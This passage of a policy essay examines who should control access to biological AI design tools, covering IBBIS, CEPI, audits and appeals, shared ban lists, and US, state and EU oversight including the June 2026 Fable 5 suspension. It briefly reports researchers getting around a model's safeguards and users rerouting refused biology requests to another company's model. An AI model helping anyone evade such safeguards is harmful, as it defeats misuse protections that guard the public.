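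The journal later accepted a version that left the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. Scientists apply to IBBIS rather than to Microsoft, stating who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether they are legitimate scientists doing relevant research. IBBIS holds the material in several tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most hazardous software. Before receiving any material, successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

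Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently. Under the terms, IBBIS may declassify material once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. A university laboratory that hosts a model on a three-year grant can rarely make such long-term commitments.

The endowment also helps make IBBIS independent. An access manager that earned a fee for each approval would have a reason to approve more people, and one that needed a new grant from Microsoft every year would have a reason to please Microsoft. An endowment avoids both problems, although Microsoft still chose IBBIS and helped design the rules.

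The arrangement's effectiveness is hard to judge because Microsoft gives no figures for applications, approvals or waiting times. Microsoft also does not describe any way to appeal the committee's decisions. Once IBBIS sends material to an approved recipient, it relies on the signed agreement because it cannot monitor what the recipient does.

A committee may also struggle to review larger numbers of applicants. An unnamed organisation that Carter and Butchello interviewed was planning to share very similar material. It expected to spend staff time on every applicant and to pay legal fees for the agreements and for complying with export controls. Suppose that a committee review costs $200 in experts' time. An endowment of $1 million that paid out 4% a year would cover 200 reviews a year. If a popular tool attracted 50,000 applicants in a year, reviewing them all would cost $10 million and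 require an endowment of $250 million.

### Whether an outsider would decide better

The main argument for an outside access manager is that developers have a stake in who gets access. A company earns money from the users it approves, an academic group earns citations, and either may receive an application from a rival. IBBIS has no competing protein model to sell, so it has less reason to favor a large customer or turn away a competitor.

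But an outside body has its own bias, toward refusal, and might turn away too many people. It would be in the news if it approved someone who later caused harm, but probably nobody would ever find out if it refused a scientist who would have improved a vaccine. It would also lack the developer's commercial reason to notice if it was refusing too many people. It should have to explain its refusals as carefully as its approvals.

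An outside committee would also know less about the tool than the developer's staff, who may recognise that a request is routine for a particular model. A committee that meets once a month would have to ask. These drawbacks are easiest to accept when a developer is about to hand over the weights of a high-risk model, because nobody can take them back. For hosted access, outside review after the decision may be enough.

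### CEPI's planned platform

The vaccine funder CEPI is building an AI platform called the Pandemic Preparedness Engine. The platform will combine data and tools for every stage of vaccine development, from tracking pathogens to applying for regulatory approval, and AI agents will carry out some of the work. Technical development has only just begun. CEPI expects the users to include researchers, public health officials, data providers and vaccine manufacturers around the world.

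The same access system will protect patients' records, human genomes and companies' private designs, so anyone who needs the full range of data and tools will have to sign contracts with CEPI even without a biosecurity check. Adding that check should therefore cause less friction than it would for a tool with no application process.

CEPI would be an outside access manager for the academic groups whose tools it hosted, but not for tools it had funded and wanted people to use. Its purpose is to get vaccines made, which gives it a reason to admit useful scientists quickly. It may also be reluctant to suspend a partner during an outbreak, when suspension would do the most damage to a vaccine project.

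CEPI wants to set clear, objective criteria in advance. It held a technical meeting in November 2025 and, with the World Health Organization's Africa office, a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026. Participants said that decisions about which users and institutions to trust should depend on the context. They also wanted representative, transparent and trusted governance. Fixed criteria make it harder to take context into account. A rule that required five publications would be easy to check on appeal, but it would shut out the young gene-therapy company in Nairobi. A reviewer using judgement might let the company in, but an outsider would find it harder to tell whether the reviewer had treated everyone alike. CEPI could reduce the problem by keeping fixed criteria and requiring written reasons for each exception.

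Speed will matter more to CEPI than to most hosts. It aims to have a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat, and a three-week access review would take a fifth of that time. CEPI could approve likely users before an outbreak, although it cannot predict every laboratory it will need.

### National laboratories and shared platforms as hosts

Staff at US national laboratories told Carter and Butchello that they already had the computers, lawyers and vetting procedures to host even very large biological models. One biodefence laboratory plans to share its generative design systems with vetted collaborators, such as university groups and biotechnology companies. If a system also includes laboratory experiments, outsiders must work on site under direct supervision. The laboratory's funders usually decide who needs vetting, and the laboratory carries out the checks.

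A host can also run a model for users without giving them any direct access to it. The national laboratory that restricts its detailed epidemic model to federal agencies runs the scenarios they ask for and briefs them on the results. The agencies never handle the model, so they cannot copy it, and they get expert help in interpreting the output. But each request takes a lot of computing power, which limits how many the laboratory can process. A similar service for protein design would be very slow for a biologist who wanted to try a thousand variants.

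The main difficulty with a government host is serving foreign users. A scientist in Brazil or India might have to give her identity and unpublished plans to an arm of the US government, and she could lose access because of a diplomatic dispute that had nothing to do with her. An international host might be easier to trust, but its members would have to agree on whose export controls applied and who would be liable for misuse.

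NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) proposed a dedicated platform for managing access to design tools. Carter and Butchello have since developed the idea. Many of the people they interviewed thought that hosting models and making them easier to use would be central to attracting users. The platform could also offer tutorials, let users compare similar tools, and show developers how people used their models. But it would need continuing funding for computers, interfaces, software updates and support staff.

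A shared platform would also save researchers from applying to each developer separately. But one mistaken refusal could shut a scientist out of every tool on the platform.

Commercial hosts could handle some access decisions sooner. Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, can require users to register and accept a licence, and several companies sell easy access to biological tools. They have the infrastructure, but they also need customers, so moving a tool from its developer to a commercial host may only change who has the conflict of interest.

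Several hosts may also offer the same model. In May, BioPharm International (2026) reported that Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, expected to provide its protein-design technology through its own platform, AWS Bio Discovery and SandboxAQ. If each host of a high-risk model wrote its own rules, an applicant rejected by one could get access through a less careful one. The developer or an outside body would have to set a minimum standard for all hosts.

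### What a reviewer would need to see

If developers continue to make access decisions, an outside reviewer needs enough information to find cases where they wrongly granted access and cases where they wrongly refused it. No single measure would be enough, because a developer could improve its results on most measures without making better decisions.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
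|---|---|---|
| A log of every application, decision and reason | Different answers for similar applicants | It leaves out people who gave up before applying |
| A sample of refusals that the reviewer judges again | How often the developer turned away people who met its criteria | The criteria themselves may be unfair |
| A sample of approvals that the reviewer judges again | How often the developer let in people who did not meet its criteria | An attacker may meet every criterion |
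| Response times | Delays so long that they amount to refusals | A developer can answer quickly by refusing more people |
| Appeals and their outcomes | Whether the developer corrects its mistakes | Few people appeal if they don't know how |
| Published reasons | Whether the developer follows its own rules | A vague reason can fit almost any decision |

Sampling would keep the work manageable. If a reviewer re-examined 100 randomly chosen refusals and found that 30 were wrong, the true share of wrong refusals would probably lie between about 21% and 39%. That would be precise enough to show that the developer had a serious problem.

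Wrong approvals are harder to measure because they may be rare. A reviewer who checked 300 random approvals and found no errors could be fairly confident that the error rate was below 1%, but among 49,000 approvals that could still mean up to 490 people wrongly approved. The reviewer should therefore sample more heavily among users of the riskiest tools, and could also submit test applications.

The log must also be reliable. To help DNA suppliers and others infer what users intended, NTI proposed in 2024 that design tools record details of how a user made a design and sign the record cryptographically, which would reveal any later change. A developer could sign its access decisions in the same way, so that a reviewer could tell if anyone had rewritten the reason for a decision after a complaint.

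The appeal could be simple. The applicant would learn which criterion they had failed, send any missing evidence and get a new decision from a different person. The developer need not tell the applicant exactly how it detects false credentials, since that would help impostors, but it should show the reviewer everything. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals and deadlines to each host. Hosts may have good reasons to set different deadlines, but each should set one.

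Appeals alone would gradually make a developer more lenient, because only rejected applicants appeal. The reviewer would see wrongful refusals but no wrongful approvals unless it looked for them, so an appeal system also needs an audit of approvals.

Review is also cheap compared with deciding every case. If 1,000 of the 50,000 applicants in the earlier example were refused and 200 of those appealed, reviews at $200 each would cost $40,000. The $1 million endowment could pay for that, though the audits would cost extra.

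### What an appeal would have added to Anthropic's bans

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows how difficult access decisions can be. It describes five cases in which biologists used Claude for work that could support weapons development. Two involved research on making viruses more transmissible or better adapted to mammals, one involved relatives of smallpox, and two involved venoms and toxins. Anthropic banned the accounts. It also says the people involved are working scientists and states, "We do not assert that they intended harm".

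All of these scientists had got around Anthropic's ban on customers in certain countries, and Anthropic gives that as its reason for the bans in the two toxin cases. One of the researchers in those two cases was looking for new painkillers and antidepressants. A reviewer who accepted Anthropic's country rules would have had to uphold this researcher's ban even if the project was benign. An appeal could have helped only if Anthropic had mistaken where the user was or applied the rule unevenly.

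Anthropic's judgements about the science would have benefited more from an outside opinion. In the first case, its filter blocked a grant application for work on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Anthropic became more suspicious because civilian researchers planned to do the work at a military institute. That is a reasonable warning sign, but military institutes also develop vaccines. In one of the toxin cases, the researcher asked Claude to keep the names of the proteins vague in official progress reports. This might have been concealment, or an attempt to protect unpublished results. An independent specialist could have asked the scientists for safety approvals and an explanation, and would have learned something even if they refused to answer.

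The public cannot check these judgements because Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries. Anthropic was right to be careful, since identifying the scientists could expose them to harm, but the only outsider who could test its conclusions is a reviewer with confidential access.

The consequences can also go beyond a lost account. After the chikungunya investigation, Anthropic shared its findings with other AI companies and with government authorities. If a reviewer later found that Anthropic had misunderstood the research, Anthropic would have to send those organisations a correction as well as restore the account.

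A reviewer might equally have found that Anthropic was too slow. A researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic says its filters confined this work to its weakest models, which mostly gave clerical help. An outside virologist could check this by reading a sample of the messages. More recently, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A reviewer could examine all 35, including any that Anthropic had decided not to act on.

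Missing records would limit any such review. In the chikungunya case, a company that served dozens of life scientists accessed Claude partly through a service that kept no data. Anthropic now argues that retaining some data is necessary to identify misuse. But under the system it designed with business customers in September, the customers hold the records, so an outside reviewer would need their cooperation as well as Anthropic's.

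The biology cases include no mention of an appeal. Anthropic has a general form for people who think it suspended their account by mistake, but its own staff decide the outcome. Appeals are most valuable to people who obey a ban, so even an independent one would have meant little to the company behind the chikungunya requests, which regained access within days and later registered under new identities.

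Anthropic concludes that filters cannot reliably separate beneficial from harmful work in these areas, and that it should offer its strongest biology abilities only through programmes for trusted users. Appeals would work better in such a programme because applicants would give their names and evidence about their work, so a reviewer would have much more information than messages from an anonymous account provide.

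### Shared exclusion lists

The chikungunya case also shows why one company's refusal may achieve little. When Claude would not answer a biology request, the software sent it to another company's model. Feldman and colleagues propose a shared list of users banned for misuse to prevent this kind of switching. An institution that lost the trust of the major hosts would lose access to most of the best hosted tools, so it would have a strong reason to supervise its researchers.

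A calculation shows both the benefit and the danger. Suppose ten hosts offer equivalent tools, and each independently catches 80% of malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate ones. The hosts also list everyone who fails a check, which goes further than Feldman and colleagues propose.

| | No shared list | Shared list |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a malicious applicant gets in somewhere | 89% | 20% |
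| What happens to a legitimate applicant whom the first host refuses | Has a 98% chance at the next host | Loses access to all ten |

If hosts share a list of rejected applicants, an attacker has to get past the first host and can't keep applying to others until one makes a mistake. But if 50,000 legitimate scientists applied, about 1,000 would lose access to every tool because a single host wrongly rejected them.

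Both effects would be smaller in practice, because an honest researcher without an institution might fail every host's check anyway, and an attacker with a convincing cover story might pass them all. A list cannot stop someone who returns under a new name or downloads an open model. It works best against established institutions, which cannot easily change their identity.

Hosts could avoid most of the harm by listing only people whose misuse they had confirmed. They would still need to agree on what counts as misuse. If Anthropic reported everyone it banned, the researcher looking for painkillers might appear alongside someone who had tried to make a weapon. A company that does business in the researcher's country could then turn him away as a biosecurity risk, though he had only broken another company's rules on which countries it serves. Each entry should therefore state the reason for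 the ban and how strong the evidence is.

Feldman and colleagues also want hosts to refuse anyone on US government sanctions, terrorism or trade-restriction lists, and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws. These rules are easier to apply because hosts don't have to judge the person's research. Hosts can still make errors, particularly when an applicant shares a common name with someone on a list. Governments also add some entries for reasons unrelated to biology.

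American banking offers a useful model for correcting mistakes. Many banks share records of accounts that customers mishandled through companies such as ChexSystems. Federal law lets people see and dispute their files, and the company must normally investigate within 30 days. Hosts of biological design AI could promise the same, and send each correction to every host that received the original entry. Police might sometimes need a host to delay telling a suspect about an entry, but the host should first have to get a reviewer's agreement and set a date for the secrecy to end.

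Sharing a list could also break competition law, because rival companies that agree not to serve a particular customer may be organising a boycott. They could use a biosecurity list to exclude a start-up that was building a competing model, or a scientist who had published embarrassing test results. In 1963 the US Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut off a Texas securities dealer's private telephone lines without telling him why or letting him respond. In 1985 the court held that the lack of a fair procedure does not by itself make such an exclusion illegal, so a court would also consider the hosts' market power and their reasons.

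The risk would be lower if an independent organisation kept the list, accepted only biosecurity entries and let each host make its own decision. Hosts would then share evidence without agreeing to refuse anyone. The list would stop fewer attackers, because some hosts would ignore it, but one company's mistake would no longer automatically shut a scientist out of the whole field.

### Who would check the checker

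An outside body can be as unaccountable as a developer. GISAID is separate from the laboratories that supply its data, yet scientists who lost access had no independent body to appeal to. Microsoft's arrangement with IBBIS provides for a successor if IBBIS can no longer operate, but Microsoft does not say what would happen if IBBIS kept operating and made poor decisions.

A reviewer that a developer hires, pays and can replace has a reason to avoid harsh findings. An endowment reduces that pressure, as would a fixed term of several years or a common fund that all developers pay into. The panel that chooses the reviewers should include biosecurity specialists, who may worry most about wrongful approvals, and laboratory scientists, who notice wrongful refusals. It should also include scientists from countries where the usual signs of legitimacy are less common.

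A second team could test the reviewer's consistency by judging 100 of its cases again without seeing the original decisions. If the teams agreed on 95, the standard would probably be clear enough for applicants to rely on. If they agreed on 60, the outcome would depend heavily on who read the file, since two people tossing coins would agree on about 50. Both teams could agree on a wrong decision, so the test could include some invented cases with known answers.

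If the outside body reports to someone with the power to act, as Bovens's ombudsman does, these checks do not require an endless chain of reviewers. A body like IBBIS could publish its refusal rates, delays and successful appeals every year, and report in confidence to the journals and funders that rely on it. If its decisions were careless or unfair, those journals and funders could insist that another organisation take over. A body that reviews a developer's decisions needs similar backing, because otherwise the developer could ignore its findings.

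## Funders, journals and governments with power over developers

A developer can ignore an outside reviewer unless someone with power over the developer backs the reviewer. Funders can withhold grants, journals can reject papers, and governments can fine a company or order it to withdraw a model. A funder can set terms before anyone trains the model, but a journal usually sees finished work, and most regulators step in once a product is in use. This timing matters most for open weights, because a developer can't recall copies that others have already downloaded.

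### What funders can demand

A funder can make a grant conditional on a biosecurity review, a risk grade or a plan for vetting users. If the laboratory breaks the terms, the funder can stop paying or refuse its next application. Grant conditions apply to the university groups that build many design tools, and most AI laws do not cover these groups.

Three funders launched the Bio Funders Compact, a public pledge, in June 2024. NTI described the compact's five commitments at a National Academies workshop, *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* (2025). Signatories promise to review biosecurity before they fund a project and to check afterwards whether the researchers followed good practice. They also promise to write a plan for doing this, put someone in charge of it and share their methods with other funders.

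None of the five commitments mentions access to AI models. A funder could keep all of them and still pay for the open release of a high-risk tool, as long as it carried out a review first. The pledge also doesn't require signatories to publish their reviews, so outsiders would struggle to tell a careful review from a formality.

Other grant conditions favour openness. Since 2023 NIH has required applicants to submit a plan for sharing their scientific data, and it expects them to share as much as is appropriate. The policy allows exceptions for legal, ethical and technical reasons, and it mainly covers data rather than model weights. Still, only groups that want to hold something back have to justify their choice.

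Funders could remove this conflict if they counted vetted access as sharing and paid for it. NTI told the workshop that government funders such as NIH should support platforms that host design tools.

Once a laboratory has published a model's weights and spent its grant, the funder can only refuse it future money. To act earlier, the funder could hold back the last payment until the laboratory has submitted a risk grade and a release plan and received an answer.

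### What journals can demand

Journals can insist on seeing a model's code, ask for a statement about biosecurity and refuse to publish. Their influence crosses borders more easily than a funder's because laboratories in many countries want to publish in *Nature* or *Science*. But journals have traditionally used this influence to make authors share more, and the scientists who protested over AlphaFold 3 wanted *Nature* to do the same.

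One exception is the Microsoft study, which *Science* published while IBBIS held the sensitive material. A university group could not easily copy this arrangement without an endowment like Microsoft's.

Journals also tend to act late. The developers of Evo 2 released its weights in February 2025 alongside a preprint, a paper posted online before peer review. An editor who later objected to such a release could reject the paper but could not retrieve the weights. NTI therefore wants preprint servers and other non-traditional publishers to agree on release policies with the journals. The operators of websites that host models could ask for a risk grade before each upload, which would cover tools that never appear in a paper.

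### US research policy mostly exempts software

Oversight of dangerous biology developed around laboratory work. According to a National Academies workshop summary, existing US policies on dual-use research typically focus on physical work and do not give researchers an effective way to assess computational studies.

The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more harmful in ways the policy lists. If a project might fall under the ban, an independent body must review it and advise the funding agency, within 90 days if possible. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such research can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years.

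The policy applies when someone proposes to make a dangerous software-designed organism. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including building models and using them to design new biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern", a category that includes institutions in certain foreign countries. Nextgov reported in *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) that the White House will instead bring agencies together to monitor developments in AI and biology.

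The exception therefore depends on who is involved rather than on what the model can do. A university laboratory could use federal money to train a model with worrying abilities, but could not use it to build a harmless model with a partner in a listed country.

The policy has several features that oversight of design tools lacks, including written definitions, a single outside reviewer, a target for response times and a yearly public report. The reviewer may also audit up to 25% of the statements in which scientists declare that the rules do not apply to their work. A similar audit would be useful where laboratories grade their own design tools.

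It is less clear when all this will be in operation. The policy gives agencies 180 days to publish their guidance, while NIH's notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), gives 120. Potentially dangerous gain-of-function projects remain suspended until the guidance and the review body are in place.

### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline in June

No US agency licenses AI models, but the Commerce Department took two of them away from every user in a single evening.

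| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence before any foreign national may use either model, and Anthropic shuts off both for everyone |
| 18 June | Four members of Congress, two from each party, ask Commerce for its evidence and legal basis |
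| 23 June | Legion Legaltech, a company, challenges the order in court |
| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls after 18 days, and access to Fable 5 returns the next day |

The reason was cybersecurity, not biology. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic said that older and weaker models it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. The government has not published its own analysis. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a possible concern about a group linked to China, but attributes this to anonymous sources.

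The order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. A host that had already verified its users could have obeyed the order without shutting everyone out, though the gene-therapy company in Nairobi would still have lost access. Verification records would also make it much easier for a government to exclude people by nationality.

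### Who made the decision

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, gave the fullest official explanation to a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said there had been no review by other agencies and that none was required. Export licence applications normally go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but this kind of letter does not need their approval.

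One member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. Kessler would not confirm the report. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked who had done the evaluation, he said this was a job for CAISI, the AI testing centre in another part of the Commerce Department.

Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, either CAISI held a different view in early June or Commerce thought that strong safeguards were not enough. The public evidence shows who issued the order, but not who judged the risk unacceptable or what standard they used.

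Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), members of Congress asked whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, what criteria Commerce would use to restore access, and who would decide.

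Of the five parts of external accountability, the order had a clear decision-maker and serious consequences. It had no published standard and did not require review by another body, and the company and its users received very little information. Congress and the courts could still question the order, but Commerce had lifted the controls by the time Kessler testified.

The order did change Anthropic's behaviour. The company trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. According to The Next Web, Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government. These are substantial concessions, but the episode gives little evidence about whether the government can choose the right restriction, because nobody outside the government has seen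 its case for this one.

### Whether export law reaches biological tools

The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It is unsettled whether the law allows this. The answer matters for biological tools because no other federal power could take one off the market as quickly.

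Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, explains that this requires a "release" of the technology, which has usually meant handing over something like source code. Giving someone a model's weights would probably qualify, but a user of a hosted model never receives them.

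The essay argues against Commerce's possible reply that a user who asks enough questions can train a copy of the model on its answers. The rules exclude a program's compiled form from this kind of control even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to the source code, so the possibility of laborious copying has not counted as a release before.

The order also covered foreigners of every nationality, although it cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China. A biological tool might fit the law better. Just Security notes that Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction, which include biological weapons. Commerce would still have to show that using a hosted model is an export.

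Export controls generally do not cover published software, so the government's legal position is very weak for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Its position is disputed when a developer hosts the model and strongest when the developer sends it to selected recipients. The risk to the public roughly follows the reverse order, with open-weight models posing the most.

### Voluntary arrangements with the US government

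Ten days before the Fable order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. Officials and developers can also choose "trusted partners" to receive a model early.

Companies may find it hard to refuse. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". In June the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, and OpenAI did so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but did not "like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export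 controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

CAISI does much of the federal government's AI testing, but it cannot force a developer to submit a model and cannot block a release. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave it a role in evaluating national security risks, including biological ones, while encouraging developers to release open weights. The plan doesn't specify what should happen when an open biological model fails an evaluation.

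In September 2026, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on AI safety. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The auditor could examine a company's access decisions if the audit contract allowed it, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

All of these arrangements are for large AI companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) found in mid-November that Congress had passed no law giving agencies broad authority over AI, either in general or in biology. It also noted that the new DNA screening policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of design tools.

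### State laws

California and New York have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model helps someone make biological weapons, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar thresholds. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

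These laws make it riskier for a company to publish a safety policy and then ignore it. If a frontier company's plan relied on vetting biologists, careless vetting could cause it legal problems. But companies still write their own plans, and neither law gives scientists who are wrongly refused access a right to appeal.

Two California bills aimed to create outside reviewers whom people can trust. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. That protection could lead a biotechnology firm to seek certification even if no safety law applied to it. But a certifier that depended on developers' fees would have a reason to be lenient. AB 1405 addressed part of that problem by requiring AI auditors to register with the state and giving people a way to report auditors' misconduct.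 Neither bill, in that form, would have required a university laboratory to have its protein model checked.

The computing thresholds exclude design tools by a wide margin. RFdiffusion used about 1/470,000 of the state threshold. Even the biggest version of Evo 2, one of the largest biological models, used an estimated 2%. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about nine trillion DNA letters. At six operations per parameter for each letter, a common rule of thumb, that comes to about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

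### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Commission has stronger standing powers than any US agency. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

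Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, including the risk that a model helps someone make biological weapons. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. GPT-Rosalind is a version of a general-purpose model, so the European Commission could probably ask OpenAI how it vets users and whether that vetting is an adequate safeguard. The Commission would have less basis to challenge a decision to turn away a legitimate scientist, because that doesn't in itself break the Act.

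Most specialised biological tools fall outside these rules. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks. The indicators are training above 10²³ operations and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. A model that produces only protein sequences would not normally qualify, however much computing power its training used. The Act also excludes models that developers build and use solely for scientific research.

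The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tests leading models for biological risks, but only with the developers' agreement. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but by autumn 2026 the government had not introduced a bill. British funders can still set conditions on grants.

The UK already vets some scientists through its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which requires many foreign researchers to get security clearance before they study or work in sensitive fields at a British university. The scheme shows that a government can make decisions about individual scientists, but it screens people by nationality and subject, so it would not help a host choose among British applicants.

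### How the rules apply to three developers

Suppose three US organisations each release a biological model:

- A university laboratory with an NIH grant publishes the weights of a protein-design model and describes it in a journal.
- A biotechnology firm with private investors and $40 million in annual revenue hosts a similar model for paying customers.
- A frontier AI company offers a life sciences version of its general-purpose model to approved organisations.

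| Source of power | University laboratory | Biotechnology firm | Frontier company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant conditions | Yes, if the funder sets them | No | No |
| Journal rules | Yes, but often after release | Only if it wants to publish | Only if it wants to publish |
| July 2026 research policy | Only if it plans to make a dangerous design or has a listed partner | No, without federal funding | No, without federal funding |
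| Export controls | Very little once the weights are public | Possibly, but the law is unclear | Commerce has used them, but the law is unclear |
| June 2026 order and CAISI testing | Not designed for it | Not designed for it | Yes, voluntarily |
| September 2026 accord | No | No | If it signed, but nobody can enforce it |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No, too little computing power | No, too little computing power | Yes |
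| EU rules on general-purpose models | No | Probably not | Yes, if it offers the model in the EU |
| UK | No | No | Testing by agreement |

The frontier company faces the most outside scrutiny, even though its model answers questions about biology while the other two developers' models design proteins directly. The university laboratory is accountable mainly to its funder and its journal, and the biotechnology firm has almost no outside oversight unless the Commerce Department sends it a letter.

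A small change can put a developer outside all the forms of oversight in the table. Suppose a few former members of the university laboratory build the next version with a private donation and post the weights online without submitting a paper. They have no grant conditions or journal requirements to meet, they use too little computing power for the state laws to apply, their model is not general-purpose, and publishing the weights takes them outside export controls. The donation would not need to be large, since many protein models are cheap to train.

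General law still applies to these developers. The United States makes it a crime to knowingly help someone build a biological weapon, but that would not cover a developer who released a tool in good faith. A victim could sue for negligence, though the developers might have few assets and it would be hard to prove that the harm would not have happened without their model. If a user later ordered DNA to build a design, a careful supplier might catch the order.

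Congress could close much of this gap with a rule based on what a tool can do instead of who paid for it. For example, the rule could require developers to notify an agency and wait for an answer before releasing the weights of any tool in a high-risk category. If that category were about as narrow as the Global Risk Index's highest one, most developers would have nothing to report. But the rule would need agreed capability tests, which do not exist yet.

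No entry in the table includes an independent appeal for refused applicants. Governments have given themselves some power over developers that approve too many people, but almost none over developers that refuse too many. Funders are in the best position to change this, because they can require any tool they pay for to have an appeal process.

### When rules arrive late

Government rules can take so long that the technology changes before they arrive. In May 2025 Trump gave officials 120 days to replace the old policy on dangerous research, but the new one took more than 14 months. In the meantime, researchers used AI to generate complete phage genomes that worked in the laboratory.

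Delay also hurts researchers. Potentially dangerous gain-of-function projects stayed frozen while officials wrote the new policy, and some of them may turn out to be acceptable. A government that restricted design tools before writing the criteria could leave scientists waiting too.

The Fable order, by contrast, took effect immediately, three days after the model's release, but Anthropic had to guess at much of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

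A law could let officials act quickly and still require them to explain their decisions. For example, an official could suspend a model immediately but would have to send the developer written reasons within three days. The suspension would end after 14 days unless an independent panel extended it. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to justify the Fable controls to someone outside the department by 26 June. Officials would have to suspend an open-weight model before its weights were published, so the law would also need to require developers to give advance notice.

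### Political misuse of access

A government that controls access could use that control to reward friends or punish critics. The Fable order raised this suspicion because, as Tech Policy Press noted, it followed earlier disputes between Anthropic and the Trump administration. Amazon's role also raises questions, since it invests in Anthropic, sells access to Anthropic's models and develops its own.

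No public evidence shows that politics drove the order. The White House also asked OpenAI to hold back a model that month, which suggests officials were worried about advanced models in general. But the secrecy makes the suspicion hard to dispel. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that major policies increasingly take effect through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

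Governments can also misuse their control over grants. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in research funding to Harvard during a dispute over campus antisemitism and how the university was run. A federal judge ruled in September that the freeze was unlawful, and the government appealed. Harvard scientists could have lost funding for reasons unrelated to their research. If officials also decided who could use the best biological tools, a university in a similar dispute might lose access to them as well.

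This is a strong argument against giving any one official control over access. It is weaker against outside oversight in general, because developers can also misuse that control and currently do not have to tell applicants why they were refused. Public criteria, written reasons and an appeal to a court or independent panel would make misuse harder for both officials and developers. Judges may defer to the government on national security, however, so an independent panel would need members with clearance to see the evidence.

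### Whether research would move abroad

Strict national rules might push developers or users to other countries, though nobody seems to have measured whether access rules make developers of biological tools relocate. Infectious disease experts told Infection Control Today in *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that they worried the July policy could leave the United States less prepared for outbreaks.

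Developers in 76 countries already build design tools, so relocation may be a smaller problem than the foreign tools that already exist. A US restriction on a common type of tool would mostly send users to one of these alternatives. For example, if Anthropic's tests during the Fable suspension were right, Americans lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days over an ability that anyone could get from a Chinese model.

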